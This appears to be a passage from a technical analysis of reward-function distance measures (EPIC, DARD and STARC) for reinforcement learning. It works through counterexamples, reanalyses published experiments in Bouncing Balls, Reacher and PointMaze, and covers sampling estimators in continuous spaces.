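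On the three-state line, where EPIC gave a distance of 0.40, R_A gives a reward of 1 for arriving in state 3. R_B is the same except that it gives 4 for the impossible jump from 1 to 3. The actions are left, stay and right, each with probability 1/3, and the agent stays where it is if it walks into an end. In Wulfe and colleagues' sampling formula, for the step from 1 to 2, S' is state 1 with probability 2/3 and S'' is state 3 with probability 1/3. The formula chooses the actions leading to S' and S'' independently, so the jump from 1 to 3 has a weight of 2/9 in the last average. With γ = 0.9, the jump's extra reward of 3 lowers R_B's transformed reward for the step from 1 to 2 by 0.9 × 3 × 2/9 = 0.6.

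| Transition | C_T(R_A) | C_T(R_B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 2 → 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 → 2 | −0.33 | −0.63 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 3 → 2 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 3 → 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With D uniform over these seven transitions, the DARD distance is 0.33, even though the transition model is exact and the two rewards agree on every transition the agent can make. This contradicts the claim in Wulfe and colleagues' appendix that DARD correctly treats such rewards as equivalent if the model is exact.

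The problem shrinks as the impossible jump gets longer. In the next table, R_A gives a reward of 1 for arriving at the far end of the line, and R_B is the same except that it gives 4 for a direct jump there from state 1. D is uniform over the possible transitions, and EPIC uses a uniform D_S.

| States on the line | Altered jump | EPIC distance | DARD distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 → 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
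| 4 | 1 → 4 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 → 5 | 0.27 | 0 |

On the five-state line, the altered jump covers four cells, but DARD's averages include only jumps of three cells or fewer. In a large environment, DARD therefore leaves out most of the impossible values that EPIC would use.

DARD reduces the number of impossible transitions in the averages but doesn't limit the influence of any one of them, so those that remain can still distort the distance a lot. If R_B assigns a reward of 100 to the jump on the three-state line, the DARD distance is 0.85, compared with 0.68 for EPIC. Under DARD, the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, which lead towards the goal, have the lowest transformed rewards, at about −20 and −19, which makes the correlation negative.

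### The action distribution matters more

D_A had no effect on the EPIC distance between R_A and R_B, but it affects the DARD distance, because the actions determine S' and S''. If D_A chooses right with probability 0.8 and the other two actions with probability 0.1 each, the DARD distance on the three-state line falls from 0.33 to 0.18. So although DARD drops D_S from the formula, the user still has to choose a distribution for the averages. Wulfe and colleagues recommend that D_A cover the possible actions densely, since a policy in training may try any of them.

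On this line, using one shared action to draw both S' and S'' would keep the jump between states 1 and 3 out of the averages, because no single action takes the agent to state 1 from one end of a possible transition and to state 3 from the other. The distance would then be 0, and shaping would still cancel. But if the reward depended on the action, the last average could still contain an impossible combination, such as moving from 1 to 2 while choosing to stay.

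### Distance without a difference in behaviour

*STARC* calls a distance complete if it gives a lower bound on worst-case regret. A complete distance must therefore be 0 between two rewards that rank all policies identically. Proposition 8 in the same paper shows that DARD is not complete.

The proof uses three states in a fixed cycle, and the agent moves to the next state whichever of two actions it takes. Both rewards are 0 on every possible transition, so every policy has a return of 0 under both. On impossible transitions, one reward is 1 for the first action and the other is 1 for the second. With uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, the distance between them is 0.998.

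This example depends on how *STARC* defines DARD. *STARC* draws the states before and after a step independently in the correlation, so two thirds of the transitions it compares are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues instead draw whole transitions from D. If D contains only possible transitions, both transformed rewards in this example are 0 everywhere and the Pearson distance is undefined. DARD is also incomplete under Wulfe and colleagues' definition. In the three-state line, every policy earns the same under R_A and R_B and D contains only possible transitions, but the distance is still 0.33.

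### Missing transitions and changed dynamics

If the transition model leaves out a possible transition, DARD may also miss a difference between two rewards. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions because it was learned from data with few of them. DARD might then treat two rewards that differ only on collisions as equivalent. They add that DARD would still detect the difference if D contained collisions, because the original reward R(s, a, s') is one of DARD's terms.

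Even an exact model of the current environment may leave out transitions that later become possible. In the corridor where the agent has to move at every step, changing the reward for staying in cell 3 gave an EPIC distance of 0.20. The DARD distance is 0 because its averages never include staying in cell 3. It therefore doesn't show that the two rewards would lead to different behaviour if the agent could later stand still.

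### A correction that is not shaping

*STARC* points out that DARD's transformed reward C_T(R), unlike EPIC's canonical reward, generally isn't a shaped version of the original reward R, because its last term depends on s and s' together in a way that potential shaping cannot reproduce. So it is unclear whether R and C_T(R) rank policies in the same order.

Applying DARD's transformation twice can also give a different result from applying it once, which never happens with EPIC's. On the three-state line, R_A's transformed reward for the step from 2 to 3 is 0.67 after one application and 0.37 after two.

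DARD's transformation can change the difference between two policies' returns, so the last step of EPIC's regret proof fails for DARD. If D covers the relevant transitions, a small DARD distance limits regret under the transformed reward, but not necessarily under the original reward.

Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD. *STARC* raises the concern that regret might be unbounded even when the DARD distance is bounded, but gives no example, though five states are enough to construct one.

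### When the reward comes two steps after the choice

Suppose a reward depends only on the current state, so that R(s, a, s') = r(s). The two terms in r(s) cancel, leaving

C_T(r)(s, a, s') = γ(r(s') − E[r(S') | s])

This is the discounted difference between the reward in the state the agent reached and the average reward in the states it could have reached. If all the successors of s have the same reward, the difference is zero for every step out of s.

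Now take an environment where the agent chooses between left and right at a fork. Every other step is forced.

| State | Next state | r | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Left or right | 0 | 0 |
| Left | Gain | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Gain | Fork | M | 0 |
| Loss | Fork | −M | 0 |

The two successors of the fork both have r = 0, and every other state has only one successor, so C_T(r) is 0 on all six possible transitions. Because the transformation is linear, u + r and u − r have the same transformed reward as u, and the DARD distance between them is 0. With γ = 0.9 and equal probabilities for left and right, the transformed reward is 0.45 for going left, −0.45 for going right and 0 for the forced steps.

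Let M be 10 and let the agent start at the fork. The table gives the returns from always making the same choice.

| Policy | Return under u + r | Return under u − r |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 33.2 | −26.6 |
| Always right | −29.9 | 29.9 |

An agent trained on u − r goes right. If u + r is the true reward, the agent loses 63.1, the whole gap between the best and worst policies. Increasing M makes this loss as large as we like while the DARD distance stays at 0. DARD is therefore not sound in the sense that *STARC* uses, and no fixed multiple of the distance and the size of the rewards limits the regret. The same construction works with any u whose transformed reward isn't constant over D, if M is large enough.

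In this example, the transformation also changes the ranking of policies, since going right is best under u − r but going left is best under its transformed version.

The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.998 if D is uniform over the six transitions, and it approaches 1 as M grows. EPIC compares the rewards in the gain and loss states with rewards everywhere else, so the difference remains.

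Better coverage can't solve the problem as long as D contains only possible transitions, because the transformed rewards agree on all of them, whatever D_A is. This contradicts Wulfe and colleagues' claim that DARD detects any difference on transitions that D contains. Here, D contains the transitions out of the gain and loss states, where the two rewards differ by 20, but the averages cancel the difference.

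With *STARC*'s version of DARD and uniform distributions, the distance would be 0.999, because the correlation would include impossible transitions such as a jump from the fork to the gain state. Including them is harmless for rewards that depend only on the current state, but for a neural network that takes both s and s' as inputs, it would bring back the unreliable values that DARD was meant to avoid.

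### Why a one-step comparison misses the difference

DARD compares each transition with alternatives one step away. The agent chooses at the fork, where both options have the same immediate reward under r. By the time the rewards differ, the agent has no alternative left for DARD to compare. In a related criticism, Nyanhongo and colleagues warn that DARD's averages may lack context from transitions further from s and s'.

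*STARC*'s correction does account for rewards further in the future. It uses V, the expected return under a fixed policy, as the potential and then averages over the possible next states. If that policy chooses left and right equally often, the correction turns r into a reward of 0.81M for going left, −0.81M for going right, and 0 for the forced steps. The later gain or loss therefore counts at the step where the agent chooses. The Pearson distance between u + r and u − r is then 1.

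The disadvantage is that the user has to compute V. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take about as much work as training a policy, and direct comparisons are supposed to avoid that work. *STARC* treats the requirement as modest, because users can estimate V wherever they can sample from the environment.

### How much depends on exact ties?

A small change in the transitions can greatly change the DARD distance. Suppose the left state leads to the loss state 10% of the time, and the right state leads to the gain state 10% of the time. The successors of left and right then have different rewards, and with M = 10 the distance rises from exactly 0 to 0.997.

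But DARD can also be far too small in an environment without exact ties. Suppose an agent in a corridor of 1,000 cells can move left, stay or move right. The reward u is 1 in even-numbered cells and 0 in odd ones, and r rises by 0.01 per cell, from 0.01 at the left end to 10 at the right end. With γ = 0.99, an agent in the middle should go to the right end under u + r and to the left end under u − r. Under u + r, it would receive about 11 per step at the right end but only about 1 at the left.

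The DARD distance between u + r and u − r is 0.017 when D is uniform over the possible transitions and the three actions are equally likely. The EPIC distance is 0.985. Neighbouring cells differ by 1 in u but by only 0.01 in r, so DARD's one-step comparisons mostly reflect u. The slope of r matters more to the agent because it adds up over hundreds of steps. A learned reward could have an error like this if it were accurate about small movements but slightly wrong about which direction is better in the long run.

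These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. In *STARC*'s test on random rewards, DARD's correlation with regret was 0.782, barely above EPIC's 0.778. The test doesn't isolate the benefit of DARD's local averages, because both EPIC and DARD also compared the rewards directly on impossible transitions. And because the rewards were random rather than learned, they were no less reliable on impossible transitions than on possible ones.

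## Do DARD distances predict policy performance better, and where do they fail?

Wulfe and colleagues measured how far several learned rewards were from a true reward, then trained policies on them to see whether smaller distances predicted better performance. In both main tasks, a reward learned by regression had a smaller DARD distance than one learned from preferences, and it also trained the better policy. EPIC did not clearly separate the two in one of the tasks. But in PointMaze, where EPIC had worked well, the DARD distance between a fairly accurate reward and the true one was as high as 0.48.

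### Two tasks and six rewards

In Bouncing Balls, the agent steers to a random goal while avoiding other balls that bounce around. It earns a reward for getting close enough to the goal, and the environment then moves the agent and the goal to new random positions. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. The true reward is a bonus for reaching the target, minus penalties for distance from it and for large actions.

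The researchers compared six reward functions in each task:

- True: the reward used to score every policy.
- Shaped: the true reward plus a potential based on the distance to the goal.
- Feasibility: the shaped reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones.
- Regression: a neural network trained to reproduce the shaped reward on recorded transitions.
- Shuffled regression (REGRESS OOD in the paper): the same kind of network, trained on recorded states paired at random with actions and next states from elsewhere in the data, as in EPIC's averages.
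- Preferences: a network trained on simulated preferences between short trajectories.

The researchers trained the regression networks on the shaped reward so that a distance could do well only if it removed the shaping. Recordings came from a policy that acted at random and from an expert. DARD's transition model was a constant-velocity rule in Bouncing Balls and the simulator in Reacher. The researchers ran the procedure five times, with new data, reward models and policies each time.

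The tables give average distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, and the average true return of policies trained on each reward.

| Bouncing Balls | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.61 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 642 | 601 | 12.2 |
| Shuffled regression | 12.3 | 9.63 | 14.4 | 6.20 | 11.9 |
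| Regression | 28.4 | 12.7 | 690 | 613 | 12.0 |
| Preferences | 110 | 60.0 | 697 | 650 | 10.8 |

| Reacher | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 529 | 221 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 30.9 | 130 | 27.3 | 60.8 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 49.7 | 184 | 182 | 175 | 82.3 |
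| Preferences | 63.5 | 251 | 165 | 170 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on the true reward performed worst, probably because shaping makes the task easier to learn. The returns therefore depend partly on how easy each reward is to learn from, which neither EPIC nor DARD is designed to predict.

### Two controls for impossible transitions

An agent never makes an impossible transition, so it can't tell the feasibility reward from the shaped one. In Bouncing Balls with random coverage, DARD gives the feasibility reward a distance of 0, while EPIC gives it 642.

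The plain Pearson distance between the true and shaped rewards, with no correction for shaping, is also 642. This suggests that EPIC fails here because it leaves the shaping in place. EPIC averages 32,768 sampled rewards, almost all for impossible transitions. The average of that many independent noise values with standard deviation 1 is typically within about 0.006 of zero, so EPIC's averages contain too little information about the potential to remove the shaping.

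The control on which DARD scores 0 doesn't test the impossible transitions that remain in DARD's last average. Noise on those transitions would have pushed the distance above 0, so the feasibility check must have accepted them as possible.

The regression network shows the same problem in a learned reward. EPIC gives it a distance of 690, which is higher than the 642 obtained with no correction and close to the 707 of uncorrelated rewards. Yet policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the shaped reward. One of the network's inputs was the squared distance between s and s', which is small for a real step but can be very large when EPIC pairs two states at random. The training data did not determine the network's output for such pairs.

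With shuffled regression, the EPIC distance drops from 690 to 14.4. The network and its target are the same and only the training transitions differ, so this is strong evidence that unfamiliar transitions caused EPIC's failure. Training on shuffled transitions is rarely practical, though. The researchers could calculate the correct reward for a teleporting ball because they had the formula, but demonstrations contain no such transitions and people would find them strange to label.

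### Ranking learned rewards in Reacher

In Reacher, the networks took the raw state, action and next state as input. Policies trained on the regression reward had an average return of 82.3, about the same as for the true reward, while those trained on the preference reward had only 32.8. With random coverage, EPIC ranks the preference reward as closer to the true reward, at a distance of 165 against 182 for the regression reward. DARD ranks the regression reward as closer, at 49.7 against 63.5, which matches the order of the returns.

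EPIC's reversal could be due to chance. If the two estimates are independent, the standard errors that Wulfe and colleagues report give a standard error of about 11 for the gap of 17 with random coverage, and 8 for the gap of 5 with expert coverage. The results show that EPIC fails to separate a reward that trains excellent policies from one that trains poor ones, but they don't establish that it rates the worse reward as better. DARD's gaps are clearer, at 14 (standard error 3) with random coverage and 67 (standard error 19) with expert coverage.

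The size of a DARD distance is much less informative than how the distances rank. Distances of 49.7 and 63.5 correspond to correlations of 0.995 and 0.992, which are nearly the same even though the two rewards' policies differ a lot. Regression and shuffled regression have distances that are further apart, 49.7 and 30.9, but their policies are about equally good.

A user also cannot set one threshold for an acceptable distance. In Reacher, a reward with a distance of 63.5 under random coverage produced poor policies, while one with a distance of 184 under expert coverage produced good ones. In Bouncing Balls, the preference reward had a distance of 110, but policies trained on it beat those trained on the true reward.

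### A small test in adapted environments

Only the regression and preference rewards resemble rewards learned in practice, so each task offers one realistic pair to rank. EPIC ranks the Bouncing Balls pair correctly too, at 690 and 697 with random coverage and 613 and 650 with expert coverage. The claim that DARD ranks learned rewards better therefore depends on the Reacher pair alone. With expert coverage, even the uncorrected Pearson distance ranks that pair correctly, at 112 for regression and 136 for preferences.

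The researchers also chose Bouncing Balls features that are prone to errors on unfamiliar transitions, which makes EPIC's failure there more severe than it might be with other features. In Reacher, they added the bonus for reaching the target and raised the number of simulator steps between states from two to five. They made both changes so that nearby transitions would have clearly different rewards, which DARD needs.

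The evidence about the size of EPIC's errors is stronger than the evidence about its rankings. A distance of 690 for a reward that trains good policies is badly misleading, however EPIC orders the other rewards. But two tasks are too few to show how often such errors occur, because that depends on how strongly a learned reward reacts to unfamiliar pairs of states.

### Random and expert coverage

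DARD's distances change more than EPIC's when the recorded transitions change. In Reacher, the regression reward's distance is 49.7 with random coverage and 184 with expert coverage, and the distances for the other two learned rewards also change by a factor of about four. In Bouncing Balls, the regression and preference distances fall by about half. Wulfe and colleagues attribute this to DARD averaging only over transitions close to the recorded ones.

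The Reacher expert keeps the tip near the target, where the reward depends mostly on whether the tip is close enough to earn the bonus. A learned reward that slightly misplaces the edge of the bonus region makes frequent errors on recordings of the expert. A random policy spends less time near that edge.

DARD ranks the three learned rewards in the same order under both kinds of coverage, so it can still rank rewards that a user compares on the same recordings. In Reacher, EPIC's distances for the regression and preference rewards hardly change with coverage, but this stability is of little use because neither set of distances separates the two rewards.

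### Small steps in PointMaze

Wulfe and colleagues also tested DARD in PointMaze, the task from Gleave and colleagues' coverage study. They trained a regression reward on the true reward without shaping. Its DARD distance was 195 with random coverage and 480 with expert coverage, compared with EPIC distances of 14.8 and 34.2. When they repeated the experiment with timesteps five times as long, the DARD distances fell to 16.3 and 47.5.

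A signal-to-noise calculation explains why short steps cause trouble. Let X be the transformed true reward, and suppose the transformed learned reward is X + N, where N is an error independent of X. The covariance of X and X + N is then the variance of X, so their correlation is

ρ = 1/√(1 + Var(N)/Var(X))

When the error N is small, the Pearson distance is about half the ratio of N's standard deviation to X's. The same error therefore produces a larger distance when X varies less.

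DARD reduces the variation in X by comparing each state the agent reaches with the other states it could have reached in one step. If the agent moves a millimetre per step and the reward is minus the distance to the goal, all the alternatives have nearly the same reward, so X is close to zero everywhere. EPIC compares each state's reward with an average over the whole maze, which preserves the difference between states near the goal and states far from it.

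If an error varied as gradually as the true reward, both would shrink by the same proportion and their ratio wouldn't change. The problem comes from errors that differ between neighbouring states or depend on the action. A network can easily have both kinds, and DARD doesn't average them away.

The next table converts the measured distances into the ratio of error to signal that would produce them.

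| PointMaze | EPIC × 1,000 | DARD × 1,000 | Error/signal, EPIC | Error/signal, DARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step, random | 14.8 | 195 | 0.030 | 0.41 |
| Original step, expert | 34.2 | 480 | 0.068 | 1.56 |
| Longer step, random | 6.34 | 16.3 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Longer step, expert | 25.4 | 47.5 | 0.051 | 0.095 |

If the error is the same size under both transformations, DARD's signal with the original step and random coverage is only about 7% of EPIC's. Making the steps five times as long should raise that share to about 36%. The network trained for the longer step also has a smaller error relative to EPIC's signal, 0.013 instead of 0.030. With both changes, the predicted DARD distance is about 0.018, close to the measured 0.0163.

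The calculation is less accurate for expert coverage, where it predicts 0.11 but the measured distance is 0.0475. DARD's signal there must have grown by more than a factor of five, or the new network's errors must have varied more gradually between neighbouring states.

### How wrong was DARD in PointMaze?

Policies trained on the regression reward performed somewhat worse than those trained on the true reward. In the original maze, their average return was −8.02, compared with −4.73 for the true reward. With the longer step, the returns were −2.59 and −2.1, so the relative loss shrank along with the DARD distance. Errors much larger than the differences between neighbouring states may therefore have made training harder.

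Even so, DARD's 480 looks too high. It implies a correlation of only 0.54, while policies trained on the poor rewards in Gleave and colleagues' experiment had returns of about −30. This comparison is approximate because Wulfe and colleagues say they couldn't exactly reproduce the earlier returns for learned rewards. Their results show that DARD can greatly exaggerate an error, but they tested only one learned reward in PointMaze, so we can't tell whether DARD would rank several rewards in the wrong order.

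PointMaze also suits EPIC unusually well. The true reward depends only on the current state and action, so networks trained on it tend to give outputs that depend little on the next state. Little harm is then done when EPIC averages over transitions to impossible next states. The regression reward also contained little shaping for EPIC to remove, since the uncorrected Pearson distances were only 6.59 and 32.1.

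Wulfe and colleagues advise using DARD only where nearby transitions have clearly different rewards in at least part of the environment. Many robot tasks don't meet this condition because they combine short control intervals with a reward that changes smoothly with distance. A user can check for this by comparing the standard deviation of the true reward after DARD's transformation with that after EPIC's. If the first is only a few per cent of the second, even a small error in the learned reward may dominate the DARD distance. Lengthening the timestep makes the rewards of nearby transitions differ more, but it also changes the task.

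### Learned transition models

Users outside a simulator will usually have to learn DARD's transition model from data. Wulfe and colleagues tested this by training neural networks on the random policy's transitions. In Bouncing Balls, the learned model made almost no difference. The regression distance with random coverage was 29.0 instead of 28.4, and the preference distance was 108 instead of 110.

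These conditions were favourable because the states had few dimensions and the network predicted each ball's motion separately. DARD also needs predictions only one step ahead, so errors don't accumulate as they would over a long simulated trajectory. The constant-velocity rule was itself only approximate, since it ignored, for instance, the other balls' random accelerations.

The learned model had a larger effect in Reacher with expert coverage.

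| Reacher, expert coverage | Simulator | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled regression | 130 | 100 |
| Regression | 184 | 143 |
| Preferences | 251 | 210 |

The order is unchanged, but the distances are 16% to 23% lower. To find the cause, the researchers examined the 200 transitions where the choice of transition model changed the transformed rewards most. The learned model consistently predicted next states in which the tip was too far from the target. It was trained to minimise squared error, and errors in very small distances add little to that total, so training did little to correct them.

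The learned transition model often predicted states clearly outside the bonus region, where a learned reward is more likely to be correct. DARD therefore sampled fewer of the difficult cases near the region's edge, and all three rewards looked more accurate than they were.

### Events the model never predicts

The same kind of error could matter more for rare events. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions.

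DARD's ability to detect an error in a learned reward can depend heavily on the transition model. Suppose the true reward penalizes arriving in a collision but the learned reward does not. DARD compares the reward for the state reached with the average for the states the agent could have reached. A recorded near miss therefore lets DARD detect the missing penalty if the transition model predicts that other actions would have led to a crash.

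Suppose the penalty is ten times the standard deviation of the rest of the transformed reward, and uncorrelated with the rest of that reward. In one recorded state out of 100, a quarter of the available actions would cause a collision.

| Transition model | No collisions in D | One collision per 10,000 transitions in D |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts collisions correctly | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Never predicts collisions | 0 | 0.05 |

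DARD can detect the missing penalty even in recordings from a driver who never crashed if its model is accurate, but not if the model never predicts collisions. Adding real collisions to D then raises the distance, but only to 0.05, which a user could mistake for ordinary estimation error in the learned reward.

A model can also err in the opposite direction by proposing next states that can't occur. DARD then evaluates the rewards on transitions to those states, so it may assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that agree on every transition the agent can make.

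### 128 random rewards

Most of the rewards in the main experiments were close to the true one. To cover a wider range, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 rewards for Reacher by randomly weighting the three parts of the true reward. The weights on the penalties for distance and large actions ranged from 0 to 1, and the weight on reaching the target ranged from −1 to 1. They then trained a policy on each reward and scored that policy with the true reward.

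Policies with high returns tended to come from rewards with small DARD distances, under both random and expert coverage. Much of this pattern came from the sign of the weight on reaching the target. When that weight was negative, the policy learned to keep the tip away from the target, and its true return fell sharply. A distance that detected little more than this sign would have produced much of the same pattern.

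Some rewards had small distances but produced poor policies. They typically gave a large bonus for reaching the target and only a weak penalty for being far from it, so the agent received little guidance before it first reached the target. In earlier experiments, longer training eventually produced good policies in such cases, so the poor policies were due to the training rather than the distance measure.

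Other rewards had large DARD distances but produced good policies, mainly under random coverage. These rewards had almost no penalty for large actions. A random policy takes large actions all the time, so this difference strongly affects the correlation. A trained agent takes them for only a few steps before it reaches the target and stays mostly still, so these exceptions disappear under expert coverage.

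The experiment provides little evidence about whether DARD is better than EPIC. EPIC distances were not reported for these rewards. All 128 rewards were also formulas with sensible values on every transition, so the experiment didn't include the unreliable values that DARD was designed to avoid.

### Later tests

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes DARD as "more predictive and accurate" than EPIC, citing work by Wulfe and colleagues. Experiments since that work have had more mixed results. DARD barely beat EPIC in *STARC*'s test on random rewards.

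Nyanhongo and colleagues tested the distances by using them to identify agents. They computed rewards from each agent's recorded behaviour, and a classifier labelled each new reward according to the closest labelled rewards. They made 28 comparisons, one for each combination of seven domains and four kinds of reward. The classifier was more accurate with DARD than with EPIC in 12 comparisons and less accurate in 16.

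DARD did best in the two simplest domains, a grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, where it beat EPIC in six of eight comparisons. In the other five domains, which include StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, it beat EPIC in only six of 20. DARD was less accurate than a Pearson distance with no correction for shaping in four of the 28 comparisons, while EPIC was less accurate than the Pearson distance in only one.

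These results don't contradict the Reacher experiment, because the classification task differed in two ways. The rewards were known only on recorded transitions, so the averages had missing values instead of wrong ones. The task was also to identify the agent behind a reward, rather than to predict how well a policy trained on that reward would perform.

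## What errors come from estimating these distances in continuous state spaces?

On a small grid, a computer can evaluate a reward on every transition and calculate EPIC's averages exactly. A continuous space has infinitely many transitions, so the user has to estimate the averages and the correlation from random samples. Suppose the user can query each reward function on any transition, possible or not. (If the user knows rewards only for recorded transitions, the averages also have gaps, which is a separate problem.)

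### EPIC's estimator

Gleave and colleagues estimate the EPIC distance in four steps:

1. Draw N_V transitions (s, a, s') from the coverage distribution D. These are the scored transitions.
2. Draw one batch of N_M state-action pairs (x, u), with x from D_S and u from D_A.
3. For each scored transition, compute Ĉ(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm̂(s') − m̂(s), where m̂(y) is the average of R(y, u, x) over the batch.
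4. Do this for both rewards and compute the Pearson distance between the two lists of N_V results.

Each x in the batch is used as a next state. The estimator computes one average for s and another for s', so the number of reward queries grows in proportion to N_V × N_M.

The formula leaves out the constant last term of the canonical reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues include this term in their version, which adds N_M² queries in total.

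### The batch acts as a state distribution

Suppose we define a distribution that gives each pair in the batch a probability of 1/N_M. Then m̂(y) is the exact average reward for leaving y under that distribution. The estimate is therefore an exact EPIC distance, but with the batch in place of D_S and D_A and the scored transitions in place of D. (The batch ties each action to one next state, whereas EPIC's definition draws them independently. The removal of shaping doesn't depend on that independence.)

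Sampling error in the averages thus affects EPIC in the same way as a small change in D_S. Replacing D_S with a batch changes m(x) by some δ(x), which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_M. Rewards of the form f(s) + g(s') are again unaffected.

On the three-state line, the EPIC distance between R_A and R_B was 0.40 with a uniform D_S, and it depended on D_S only through the probability of state 3. An estimate therefore depends only on how often state 3 appears in the batch.

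| Batch | State 3 appears | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pairs | never | 0 |
| 10 pairs | twice | 0.29 |
| 10 pairs | five times | 0.48 |
| 1,000 pairs | 318 times | 0.39 |
| 1,000 pairs | 348 times | 0.41 |

The last two rows are about one standard deviation below and above the expected count. Small batches also bias the estimate. The average estimate over all possible batches of ten is 0.37, so averaging the results from more batches of ten would not bring the estimate to 0.40.

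### One batch for every transition

Two equivalent rewards get an estimated distance of exactly 0, even if the batch contains a single pair. Suppose we add the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R, and let Φ̄ be the average of Φ over the states in the batch. The terms in Φ(s) and Φ(s') cancel as they do in the exact formula. The average for s' leaves γ²Φ̄ and the average for s leaves −γΦ̄, which add up to −γ(1 − γ)Φ̄. Every scored transition uses the same batch, so this remainder is a constant and doesn't affect the Pearson distance.

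If the user drew a fresh batch for each scored transition, Φ̄ and the residue would vary between transitions. The residue's standard deviation would be γ(1 − γ)/√N_M times that of Φ under D_S. Computing the omitted constant separately for each batch would cancel the residue, but it would require N_M² extra queries per transition.

Using separate batches for s and s' is much worse, because the residue no longer has the factor 1 − γ that made the previous one small. It becomes γ²Φ̄₂ − γΦ̄₁, where Φ̄₁ and Φ̄₂ are the averages over the batches for s and s' respectively.

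For example, the estimated distances below are between a reward and a shaped copy of it, with γ = 0.99 and batches of 100. The reward depends only on the current state, so its own averages have no sampling error. The shaping potential has a standard deviation ten times that of the canonical reward.

| Batches | Residue relative to canonical reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| One for all transitions | Constant | 0 |
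| A fresh one for each transition | 0.0099 | 0.005 |
| Separate ones for s and s' | 1.39 | 0.46 |

The true distance is 0 in every row. With γ = 0.5, the estimated distance in the second row would be 0.12, so fresh batches cause little error only when γ is close to 1.

Sharing a batch also helps with rewards that aren't equivalent. In a continuous space, s and s' are usually close together, so if the reward function is smooth, m̂(s) and m̂(s') have similar sampling errors. If γ is also close to 1, most of the error cancels in γm̂(s') − m̂(s).

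Sampling can badly distort a distance when shaping does not cancel exactly. *STARC* estimated a STARC distance in Reacher, which has 11 state dimensions and two action dimensions. On that distance's scale, equivalent rewards are 0 apart, unrelated ones about 1.41 and exact opposites 2. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a reward that differed only by shaping, when it should have been 0. It was 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

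*STARC* suggests that the estimates are too large because they sum absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That doesn't explain why the distance to the negative reward was estimated at 1.71 instead of 2. Noise that weakens the correlation would explain both errors, since it moves every distance towards the value for unrelated rewards. The estimates are still useful for ranking because they put the rewards in the expected order, but they would give the wrong answer about whether two rewards are equivalent.

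### Precision and cost in PointMass

Gleave and colleagues ran EPIC at two sample sizes in PointMass, a task where an agent moves along a line. At each size, they made 25 comparisons between five hand-written rewards. They repeated the estimates with several random seeds and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the spread across seeds.

| | Quick version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| N_V and N_M | 4,096 each | 32,768 each |
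| Seeds | 3 | 30 |
| N_V × N_M | 17 million | 1.07 billion |
| Time | 17 seconds | 6,738 seconds |
| Widest interval | 0.023 | 0.0056 |
| Average interval | 0.0086 | 0.0023 |

The full version took about 400 times as long and narrowed the intervals by a factor of about four. It used eight times as many samples and ten times as many seeds, so the larger samples account for only part of the improvement.

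The quick version's confidence interval is probably too narrow. Gleave and colleagues used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the estimates and measures how much their average varies. With only three estimates, the interval can't extend beyond the lowest and the highest. For normally distributed estimates, a standard t-interval would be about 2.6 times as wide on average. Even with an interval that wide, the quick version would easily distinguish distances of 0.1 and 0.3.

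EPIC needs few steps in the environment because it recombines states and actions already collected. The full version collects 65,536 timesteps per seed, whereas training one PointMass policy takes a million. This matters most for a physical robot, where collecting a timestep takes far more resources than querying a reward model.

If N_V and N_M are equal, doubling both quadruples the number of queries, while doubling the number of seeds only doubles it. Once the batch is large enough, reducing random variation therefore takes fewer queries with extra seeds than with larger batches. Extra seeds don't remove the bias from small batches, such as the difference between 0.37 and 0.40 on the three-state line.

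### How many scored transitions?

Even with exact averages, the correlation has its own sampling error. For independent, normally distributed values, the standard error of an estimated distance d is approximately

d(1 − d²)/√N_V

The formula gives an error of at most 0.006 with 4,096 scored transitions and at most 0.002 with 32,768. Actual errors can be larger, because consecutive steps of a trajectory resemble each other and many rewards are far from normally distributed. In PointMass, the widest interval of the full version is more than three times as wide as the formula gives for an average over 30 seeds.

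The formula fails badly when two rewards differ only on rare transitions. If they disagree on one transition in 10,000, a sample of 4,096 independent transitions has a 66% chance of missing every such transition, and a sample of 32,768 has a 4% chance. When the sample misses them all and the averages don't reflect the disagreement either, the estimated distance is 0. The interval won't show this error if every seed misses the same rare transitions.

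The intervals also depend on what the researchers repeat. Wulfe and colleagues note that the seeds in the EPIC study differ in the samples drawn from one dataset, while their own five seeds also use new data and newly trained rewards. Someone comparing two training methods needs an error estimate that includes this extra variation. For the three learned rewards in Bouncing Balls and Reacher, the standard errors of Wulfe and colleagues' DARD distances were 3% to 12% of the distance.

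### DARD's estimator

DARD can't share one batch across all transitions, because the next states it needs depend on where each transition starts and ends. For each scored transition, Wulfe and colleagues take N_A actions and use the transition model to draw N_T next states per action. Doing this from s gives a set of states x', and doing it from s' gives a set of states x''. The estimate is

Ĉ_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ mean R(s', u, x'') − mean R(s, u, x') − γ mean R(x', u, x'')

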